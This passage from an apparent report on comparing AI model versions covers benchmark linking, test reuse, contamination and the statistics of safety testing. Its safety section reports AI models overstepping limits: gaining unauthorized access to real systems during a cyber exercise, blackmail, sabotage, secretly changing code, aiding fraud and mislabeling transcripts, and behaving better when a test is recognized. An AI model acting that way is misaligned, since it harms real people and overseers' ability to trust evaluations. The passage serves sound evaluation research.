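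METR's new task collection shows how much a revised test can matter. In January 2026, METR went from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 of the existing tasks, leaving about 100 unchanged. Four of the models it measured with both versions were:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
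| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models were the same, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. But GPT-5's horizon is 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old tasks and 61 times on the new ones. Dividing GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks by GPT-4's on the old ones gives 40, which differs from the ratio on either set of tasks. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and random variation, and less to the new software.

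In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) asked whether a constant factor could convert old horizons into new ones. If so, plotting new horizons against old ones on logarithmic scales would give a slope of 1. Costa found a slope of 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39) for the seven models with both measurements. When the horizon on the old tasks doubles, the horizon on the new tasks therefore grows by a factor of about 2.3.

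This result depends heavily on the two GPT-4 versions, whose horizons are far shorter than the others'. In METR's published figures, the slope for the remaining five models is close to 1, so a constant factor might be enough for recent models, but five models are too few to settle this. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 shared models, and recommends choosing them to cover the whole range of scores.

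The right conversion can also depend on the scale used for the scores. For six models tested on both MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 1.31 using percentages and 0.98 using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A fixed shift therefore fits the log-odds well but not the percentages.

### When an item's relative difficulty changes

Anchor items work only if they are equally hard, relative to the other items, for both versions. In psychometrics, an item shows differential functioning if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. The same can happen with models, for example if developers trained the new version heavily on one subject.

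Suppose a link relies on 40 anchor items, and 10 of them have become easier by 1 unit for the new version for a reason unrelated to its general ability. The anchors are then 0.25 units easier on average, and the link overestimates the new version's ability by 0.25 units. In the earlier example, that error would account for most of the 0.3-unit gain. For an item with an even chance of success, an error of that size changes the predicted chance by about 6 percentage points.

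To look for such items, the evaluator can link the tests, check which anchors are still unusually easy or hard for one version, and then link the tests again without those anchors. This works if only a minority of the anchors have changed. If all of them became easier by the same amount, perhaps because the new version had seen them in training, the result would look like an improvement in ability, and the evaluator would need fresh items to tell the two apart.

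METR's time horizons have a related problem because they measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. If the new tasks are harder for models than older ones that take people equally long, horizons will fall even if the models haven't changed. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) considers letting a task's difficulty for models differ from its human time. METR thinks this is fairly unlikely to move the results outside the existing confidence intervals.

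Differences in relative difficulty matter most when two models are close. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items in five benchmarks that favored some model families over others of equal ability. They kept the half of each benchmark with the least favoritism, preserving its mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within 1 point of each other swapped places. Random halves of those benchmarks typically reversed only 11% to 25% of the pairs. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the selected half reversed no more pairs than a random half.

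Successive versions usually belong to the same model family, where the effect was smaller but still present. On the four affected benchmarks, dropping the items reversed the order of close pairs within a family about 10 percentage points more often than random halves did. These pairs came from different developers adapting the same model family, so the figure could differ for two versions from one developer.

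## Reused and leaked tests

A test can favor a new version because of how developers used the test beforehand, much like the practice effect in people. This can happen in two ways. In test reuse, developers repeatedly choose between versions or training methods by their scores on the same items, which inflates the winner's score even if no version trained on those items. In contamination, the items, their answers or close copies get into the training data, so the model can learn them.

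### Choosing the best of several versions

When several candidates are equally good, the highest-scoring one tends to look better than it is, as in the earlier example of ten training checkpoints. If ten candidates' scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.3 points, too high. If the old version was the only candidate when it was tested, the developer will on average report a 2.3-point gain when nothing has improved. The highest score is on average 3.8 points too high with 100 candidates and 4.9 with 1,000.

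Real candidates differ in quality, so picking the highest score is still sensible. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner will score an average of 3.3 points above the group's mean, and half of that lead will be real. Candidates that answer the same questions share some question noise, which moves all their scores together and favors none. If the candidates are equally good and the errors of any two are correlated at 0.7, the inflation falls from 2.3 points to 1.3.

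Rerunning the winner on the same questions removes only the luck in its answers. If answer noise and question noise contribute equally to the 1.5-point error, about half of the 2.3 points will remain after any number of reruns. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends avoiding this by keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

### When each score guides the next attempt

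Scores can inflate much faster if developers use each result to decide what to try next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with a competition leaderboard attack that requires no skill at the task. The attacker submits many random answer sheets for a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits the majority answer to each question.

With 4,000 questions and 500 random sheets, the best single sheet would score about 52.4%. The majority vote would score about 58%, because each sheet the attacker kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. On new questions, the majority vote would score 50%. For k submissions and n questions, the inflation grows roughly with √(k / n), or with √(log k / n) if the attacker fixes every submission in advance. A developer who tries hundreds of small training changes and combines those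 that raised the score does something similar unintentionally.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed that an ordinary analysis can go wrong in the same way. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (reserved for testing). Each had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then predicted each label by a vote of the 500 with the strongest training correlations. Accuracy on the holdout set was above 63% because they had already used that set to choose the attributes.

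### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, called Thresholdout, puts software between the developer and the holdout:

1. The developer submits a model, and the software computes its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two accuracies differ by less than a threshold, the software returns the training accuracy, so the developer learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
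3. If they differ by more, the software returns the holdout accuracy plus some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, if a model scores 80% in training and 78% on the holdout, the software reports 80%. If the model scores 80% and 71%, the software reports a score near 71% and the budget shrinks by one. The software also adds noise to the threshold and to each comparison, so the developer can't work out exact holdout scores from the point where the answers change. The method borrows from differential privacy, a way of releasing statistics that barely depend on any one record, so no single holdout item can influence the developer's later choices very much.

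In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave a valid estimate of the accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 attributes that predicted the label, the method still found a good classifier.

The method suits a developer who wants to know whether a result is roughly sound, but it is too coarse for most comparisons of successive versions. A 4-point threshold can hide a 2.5-point gain. The formal guarantee, taken literally, also requires about 55 million holdout items to answer 100 queries to within 5 points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and note that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. Language models have no training accuracy comparable to a test score, but a score on a public practice test could replace it because the proof allows any rough first estimate.

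### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's best score so far by more than a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old score. This hides small random differences, so the participant can't exploit them. In the worst case, the error grows with the cube root of log(k) / n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, so the bound for a million submissions is only about 1.3 times the bound for a thousand.

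The form of the Ladder meant for real competitions uses a margin of one standard error of the paired difference. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, one new version gained 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.2, so the Ladder would show its score of 62.5%. The other new version gained 0.5 points, so the Ladder would show the old 60.0% again. The margin is lenient, since an equally good version has about a one-in-six chance of passing it. But each lucky pass raises the score that the next submission has to beat, so such passes soon become rare.

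Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a photo-quality competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and only a few places in the top ten changed. The competition had already shown little overfitting. They suggest that reuse sometimes does little harm because developers who check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

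The Ladder can't detect regressions between model versions, because it gives a worse version the previous best score. It also assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a company that submits under many names could defeat it.

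### Older evidence from image classifiers

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same public tests for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt two of these tests in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

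| Test and model | Original images | New images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, fourth-best model | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Chance can't explain these drops, because the 95% intervals for the new ImageNet scores extend at most 1 point either way. Recht and colleagues argue that reuse doesn't explain them either. Later models fell less on the new images than earlier ones did, whereas reuse should have inflated their original scores more and made them fall further, because they came after more years of tuning on the same test images. Each extra point on the original test went with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet images.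 More likely, the new images were slightly harder, since using only the easiest new candidates restored the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

The argument about later models, however, depends on the scale. Drops measured in percentage points tend to be smaller for a model at 98% accuracy. In log-odds, the best CIFAR-10 model dropped by 1.06 and the random-features model by 0.78, the pattern reuse would produce. On a scale based on the normal distribution, both dropped by 0.45. The data are therefore compatible with a small, growing effect of reuse, but not with the idea that years of progress were an illusion.

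The stable ranking is stronger evidence, but it covers models whose scores differ by up to 48 points. The order changed among models with similar scores, and successive versions of one model are often that close. The best ImageNet model fell to third place on the new images, and the fourth-best rose to first.

Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, provided a cleaner test. It splits each hidden test set in two, so both parts come from the same source. It shows scores on one part during the competition and uses the other for the final ranking. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), Roelofs and colleagues studied about a hundred of these competitions in 2019 and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were "deeply surprised" by the result.

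Reuse can still do harm on a smaller scale. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best training settings. About 40% of them had at least some overtuning, which means choosing a setting that looks better on the validation data but does worse on new data than one the search had already found.

### Why language models may differ

The older results came from large tests. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes that machine-learning test sets usually have at least 10,000 examples, which limits how much a lucky choice can raise the score. At 62% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.5 points on 10,000 items and 2.2 points on 500. Choosing the best of ten equally good candidates therefore inflates the score by about 0.7 points on the large test and 3.3 on the small one. Many language-model tests have 500 items or fewer.

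Developers can also test many candidates privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the top scorer's rating would on average be about two standard errors too high. The leaderboard's operator objected that the variants were not equally good, so a simulation that treated them as identical exaggerated the effect. Private testing both helps a company find a better model and inflates that model's first score. Votes cast after the release would gradually correct the inflation if the leaderboard stopped counting the earlier ones.

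The same study found that training on data from the leaderboard could raise a model's score on similar prompts by up to a relative 112%. It measured this on a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, not with the leaderboard's human votes. The gain resembles what happens when people practice for one kind of test and get better at it without having memorized the answers. Kaggle's competitors couldn't train on the hidden labels, but a language model learns from huge amounts of public text that may include the test, its solutions and discussions of both.

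### Private questions as a control

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, an early attempt to measure contamination in language models. GSM1k contains more than 1,000 new problems written to match GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps between the two scores, which suggests that they had partly memorized it.

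Newer projects keep a large supply of private questions. For *LLMEval-3* (2025), since published as *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues collected 78,009 questions from Chinese university exams and expanded them to about 220,000, for example by turning each multiple-choice question into several fill-in-the-blank ones. Each evaluation draws 1,000 at random, and GPT-4o grades the answers from 0 to 3. The researchers tested nearly 50 models between late 2023 and mid-2025, with at least three runs each.

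Researchers looked for leaks by deleting part of each of 1,000 questions and asking six models to fill it in. A question counted as recalled if a model succeeded in at least two of three attempts.

| Model | Private questions | C-Eval | AGIEval (Chinese) | AGIEval (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 179 | 224 | 248 | 179 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 136 | 153 | 97 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 76 | 117 | 105 | 66 |
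| o3-mini | 75 | 45 | 74 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 62 | 86 | 54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 72 | 77 | 55 |
| Average | 82 | 109 | 124 | 85 |

The column for private questions is the most useful because it shows how often a model can fill the gap without having seen the question. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 179 of them, so its 179 completions on the English part of AGIEval are not evidence of a leak. On the Chinese part it completed 248, which is 69 more than on the private questions, a difference of nearly four standard errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all models recalled far more of the public questions. Their counts support this for most models on the two Chinese tests, but not for o3-mini, and give it almost no support on the English test.

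They also argue that the public tests rank models differently from the private questions, citing rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 that are not statistically significant. The reported p-values imply that each correlation used only six models. With six models, the 95% interval around 0.71 runs from about −0.2 to almost 1, so the rankings could be nearly the same or almost unrelated.

Drawing new questions for each evaluation protects the private supply, but it can give up the advantage of pairing, which means testing both models on the same questions. If two models each get about 90% right on separate sets of 1,000 right-or-wrong questions, their scores must differ by about 2.6 points for the gap to be significant. An evaluator comparing two versions can keep the advantage of pairing by drawing one new set and giving it to both.

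### Two coding tests in 2026

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) cited faulty tasks and contamination as reasons for no longer reporting scores on it.

Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the checks required details that were not in the task description, such as a particular function name. If those 82 tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

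GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, worth 6.2 points, or about as much as the best score had risen in six months. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only". GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django, the software it was repairing, had added this parameter around version 4.1. It could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the test. Such knowledge is useful to a programmer, but here it let the model pass a check that the task description alone didn't explain.

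OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact task details in some cases. Gemini gave the correct change and its line numbers when given only a task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had been exposed to the tasks, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised their scores. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this.

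OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had revealed fewer leaks there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too, on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit with AI agents classified 200 of the tasks as broken, and human engineers put the number at 249.

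A score of 80.3% means the best model solved 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. The main fault in about 30 tasks according to the agents, and 69 according to the engineers, was that the checks were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. To pass these, it had to guess an unstated requirement or know it from elsewhere, unless the reviewers were wrong about the task. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written and also raised the possibility of memorized answers.

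Answers can also leak during the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. The answers were in the test's files, not the training data, so this isn't contamination, and an evaluator can fix it by removing them. Changes to the test setup can also affect scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the test "Flawed" and notes a major upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, so scores from before and after that month may differ partly because of the upgrade.

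### What detection methods miss

No single method shows both that exposure happened and how much it changed the score:

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data for test items | Exact or close copies | Paraphrases and translations, and any data that outsiders can't see |
| Asking the model to complete or recite an item | Text that the model can reproduce | Answers that it learned but doesn't recite |
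| Looking for success on nearly impossible items | Knowledge from outside the task | Leaks of items that the model could have solved anyway |
| Comparing scores on used and fresh items | The size of the effect in points | Which items leaked, and whether the two sets differ in difficulty |

Recitation tests can also give false alarms. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 exactly guessed a hidden answer option in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, more than half the time. Some options are easy to infer from the others, so this figure needs a baseline from questions the model can't have seen. Failure to recite is also weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a test, because the model may refuse to recite text that still influences its answers.

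Only the comparison with fresh items detects test reuse as well as leaks. If a developer picked a checkpoint because it happened to do well on 500 particular questions, that choice leaves no trace in the training data and gives the model nothing to recite.

### Correcting a gain for exposure

Suppose an evaluator gives two versions a widely used test and a fresh alternate form with different items:

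| | Used test | Fresh form |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70 | 66 |
| New version | 78 | 69 |
| Gain | 8 | 3 |

The part of the gain that is specific to the used test is

(78 − 70) − (69 − 66) = 5 points

If each gain has a paired standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error of this 5-point gap is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 9.2, so the used test probably exaggerated the improvement, but the evaluator can't tell whether it did so by less than 1 point or by more than the 8 points it showed. The gain on the fresh form, 3 points with an interval from about 0.1 to 5.9, is the better estimate of what users will notice on new questions.

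This subtraction assumes above all that both forms are equally sensitive to real gains. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test shows that the assumption can fail even if the researchers copy the original procedure carefully. If a real gain of 1 point on the used test corresponds to s points on the fresh form, the evaluator should divide the fresh gain by s before subtracting it:

| Sensitivity of the fresh form (s) | Real gain on the used test's scale | Specific to the used test | Standard error |
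|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 1.69 (the CIFAR-10 slope) | 1.8 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

If the fresh form is half as sensitive as the used test, the evidence for exposure disappears. The evaluator can estimate s by giving both forms to several older models whose training ended before either form was published. Those models' scores should cover the range in question, because sensitivity may differ between weak and strong models.

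The calculation also measures only the change in exposure between the two versions. If the old version had already seen half of the used test, its score of 70 was also too high, and the 5 points understate how much exposure contributed to the new version's 78. The 4-point gap between the old version's two scores isn't enough to tell whether this happened, because the fresh form may be harder.

The calculation also doesn't show what caused the 5 points. They could come from memorized answers, a lucky choice of checkpoint, or training on very similar tasks. Some benefits of exposure may also carry over to the fresh form, as the benefits of practice do in people, especially if the new items differ only in surface details.

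Small exposure effects are hard to measure. With the 14.5% churn from the earlier example, an evaluator would need about 640 items on each form to get a standard error of 1.5 points, and about 5,600 on each to detect a 2-point exposure effect with 80% power.

### Building and protecting a fresh form

The simplest way to get two comparable forms of a test is to write all the items at once, split them at random and keep one part hidden. The parts then differ only by chance in difficulty and sensitivity. Recht and colleagues would have preferred such a split for their study but knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they had to imitate a ten-year-old procedure. Researchers counterbalance the order of the forms when testing people, but models don't need this because answering one form doesn't change their weights.

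Using a hidden form can compromise it. When an evaluator tests a hosted model, the questions go to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues' system withholds the answers, but the company could still store the questions and train on them. Developers who see scores on the hidden form can also choose versions by those scores, which brings back the selection effect even without a leak. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) therefore suggests keeping several test sets and, after each round, turning the one just used into a validation set, which developers may freely use for tuning. To compare two model versions this way, the evaluator has to give both the next unused form at the same time, before the developer withdraws the old version. The old version's score from an earlier form can't replace that run.

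## Safety scores, rare behavior and models that recognize tests

Safety tests measure how often a model does something it shouldn't, such as helping with a harmful request, deceiving a user or exceeding its instructions. Random variation in answers, changes of judge and training on test items distort these scores as they do capability scores. Safety is also harder to measure because the worst failures are often too rare to count reliably, and because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

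### Counting rare failures

A model that passes 300 independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 passes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of roughly 3/n on the failure rate. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at that confidence level takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

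Comparing two versions is harder. Suppose the old version fails 2 times in 1,000 trials and the new one fails 7 times. The failure rate has more than tripled, but two equally safe versions would split nine failures at least this unevenly about 18% of the time. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.2% from one of 0.7% with 80% power takes about 2,800 trials per version, or about 3,200 with Fisher's exact test. Giving both versions the same prompts helps only if they tend to fail on the same ones. Even if the new version failed on both prompts that the old one failed on, plus five others, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.06.

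A small number of runs can miss even a frequent failure. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. At a rate of 21%, an evaluator would have a 31% chance of missing the behavior in five runs, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

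The count also depends on which transcripts evaluators search and how many incidents the search misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. A fourth turned up in a set of transcripts the scan had missed, from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is only modest evidence that the scan catches nearly everything, because a scan that detects each such incident half the time would still find all four known ones 1 time in 16. If an evaluator improves the scan between two model versions, the new version can appear to fail more often because the scan misses less.

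### Requiring evidence that a version is not worse

If a developer holds back a new version only when its failure rate is significantly higher than the old one's, the easiest way to pass is to run a small test. The version with 7 failures in 1,000 trials would pass, although the data are compatible with an increase of almost 1 percentage point.

In a non-inferiority test, the developer must show that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. An equivalence test also uses a margin, but it must rule out large changes in either direction. The new version passes the non-inferiority test if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the increase in its failure rate is below the margin, which gives a one-sided 5% test. With a margin of 0.5 points, the version with 7 failures would not pass, and a smaller test would make passing harder.

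This protection comes at the cost of false alarms. Suppose the old version fails in 2% of trials and the margin is 1 point. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level wrongly holds back 5% of equally safe versions, however many trials the developer runs. The non-inferiority test wrongly releases 5% of versions that are 1 point worse. The other errors depend on the number of trials:

| Trials per version | Ordinary test releases a version that is 1 point worse | Non-inferiority test holds back an equally safe version |
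|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58% | 52% |
| 2,500 | 27% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 3% |

With 1,000 trials, about half of equally safe versions fail the non-inferiority test. A developer can reduce these false alarms by running more trials or accepting a wider margin. A false alarm also becomes more likely as the number of tests grows. If a version must pass 20 independent tests of this kind with 5,000 trials each, an equally safe one will fail at least one of them about 42% of the time. A failed test is therefore a reason to collect new trials on that behavior before concluding that the version is worse.

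With 5,000 trials, a version that is half a point worse still passes about half the time, so several releases in a row could each add half a point. Comparing each version with a fixed reference version, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the accumulated increase.

### How refusals vary between runs

Many safety tests send a model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four small open models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, got more than one label across the 20 answers. The table shows the share that got more than one label in the five answers at a single temperature:

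| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

One odd label is enough to make a prompt count as unstable, so these figures would rise with more answers per prompt and are not comparable with the earlier flip rates between two runs. The judge also causes some of the variation. At least 9 of the 81 unstable prompts for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 were unstable only because of the judge. With a different judge, Llama's share of unstable prompts over all 20 answers rose from 27% to 32%.

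Much of the variation cancels out in the total score. At temperature 1.0, an average of 7.4% of Llama's answers to a prompt had a different label from the most common one. The standard error from answer noise is therefore at most about 0.9 points for a refusal rate based on all 876 prompts, or 1.3 points for the difference between two such runs. Results for single prompts are much less certain. Larsen found that one answer from Llama at temperature 1.0 matched the result from repeated answers only 90.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% at temperature 0.

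Requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable, with about 89% of the 112 prompts giving unstable results, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The mix of prompts in a refusal test therefore affects both its score and its noise. Stability does not measure safety, because a model that complied with every request would be perfectly stable. Gemma was the most stable of the four models and refused least often.

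### When attack success rates are comparable

Evaluators also have people or programs try to make a model break its rules, and report the share of attempts that succeed, called the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that can't support them. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each validly measures what the evaluator wants to know.

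The rule for counting successes can change what a safety score measures. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to each prompt are harmful. An evaluator who takes one answer per prompt will report a rate of about 1%. One who takes ten and counts a prompt as a success if any answer is harmful will report about 9.6%. Both figures are correct, but if a developer switched rules between versions, the reported rate would change nearly tenfold even if the model behaved the same. Using different prompts or a different limit on the number of attempts can also change the rate when the model's behavior has not changed.

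Judge errors can distort safety scores, especially when real failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 1% of harmless ones. If the true rate rises from 0.2% to 0.7%, the measured rate rises from 1.18% to 1.62%, so a 3.5-fold increase looks like a 1.4-fold one. Most of the flagged answers are harmless in both cases. Detecting the change takes about 11,000 trials per version, compared with 2,800 if the judge made no errors. Having people check every flagged answer removes most of this error and takes little work, because there are few answers to check.

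### A decline hidden in an average

Developers often combine several kinds of behavior into one score, which can hide a large drop in one of them. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 49 models from eight families in conversations where GPT-5.5 played a person in emotional distress seeking support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each conversation from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions.

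From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the average of the nine dimensions fell by only 0.32 points, but the score for advice restraint (knowing when not to give advice) fell by 2.44. That drop alone lowered the average by 0.27 points, about 85% of the total decline, while the other eight dimensions barely moved.

When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem, its score for advice restraint rose by 3.46 points, which put it above GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. GPT-5 could apparently still hold back advice, but did so less by default. A user who didn't know to add the instruction would still get the worse behavior.

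The drop ranged from 1.38 to 2.22 points when other models played the distressed person. Scores varied by about 1.4 points between judges but by only about 0.1 when the same judge was rerun, so repeated grades from one judge would make the scores look much more certain than they are. On a set of human conversations, the judges' scores correlated weakly with the supporters' own ratings, at about 0.40 by one measure and 0.15 by another. The decline is therefore convincing evidence of a change in what these judges measure, but weaker evidence of a change that people would notice.

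### Training on cases like the test

Safety training can raise a test score without making a model much safer elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with three fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They further trained Claude Sonnet 4, whose original training data predated the publication of the scenarios, on several sets of examples:

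| Additional training | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned behavior on the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model resists the temptation | 30 | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with better answers that discuss ethics | about 30 | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test nearly eliminated the bad behavior in the test but didn't reduce it in a separate automated audit of other situations. The advice examples were much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on them matched the best test score with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better on the audit.

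This resembles a practice effect in people. The training scenarios were new, so the model couldn't repeat remembered answers, but like the test, they gave it a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Another blackmail scenario with only the surface details changed would therefore be a poor alternate form of the test. The audit worked better because its situations differed more from the training.

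An audit has a different scale and may differ in difficulty, so it isn't strictly an alternate form. An evaluator can only check whether both scores improve, not subtract one gain from the other as in the earlier example with a used test and a fresh one. The audit in this study also came from the same company as the training data, and its standards may overlap with the principles that the advice examples taught. An audit by another organization would be a stronger check. Kutasov and colleagues did use the same older edition of the audit for all the models they compared, so a change of edition can't explain the differences.

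The same problem affected a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from that training. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Still, Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail score was a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

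Small details of a scenario can change how often a model misbehaves. Sonnet 4, for example, misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. An evaluator who used different names when testing two model versions could mistake the effect of the name for a difference between the models.

New scenarios can reveal failures that old ones miss. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues followed up the blackmail research with new simulations, in which leading models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. These results don't show that newer models are worse, because older ones might have done the same. An evaluator has to run the old versions on the new scenarios to find out.

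### When a model recognizes a test

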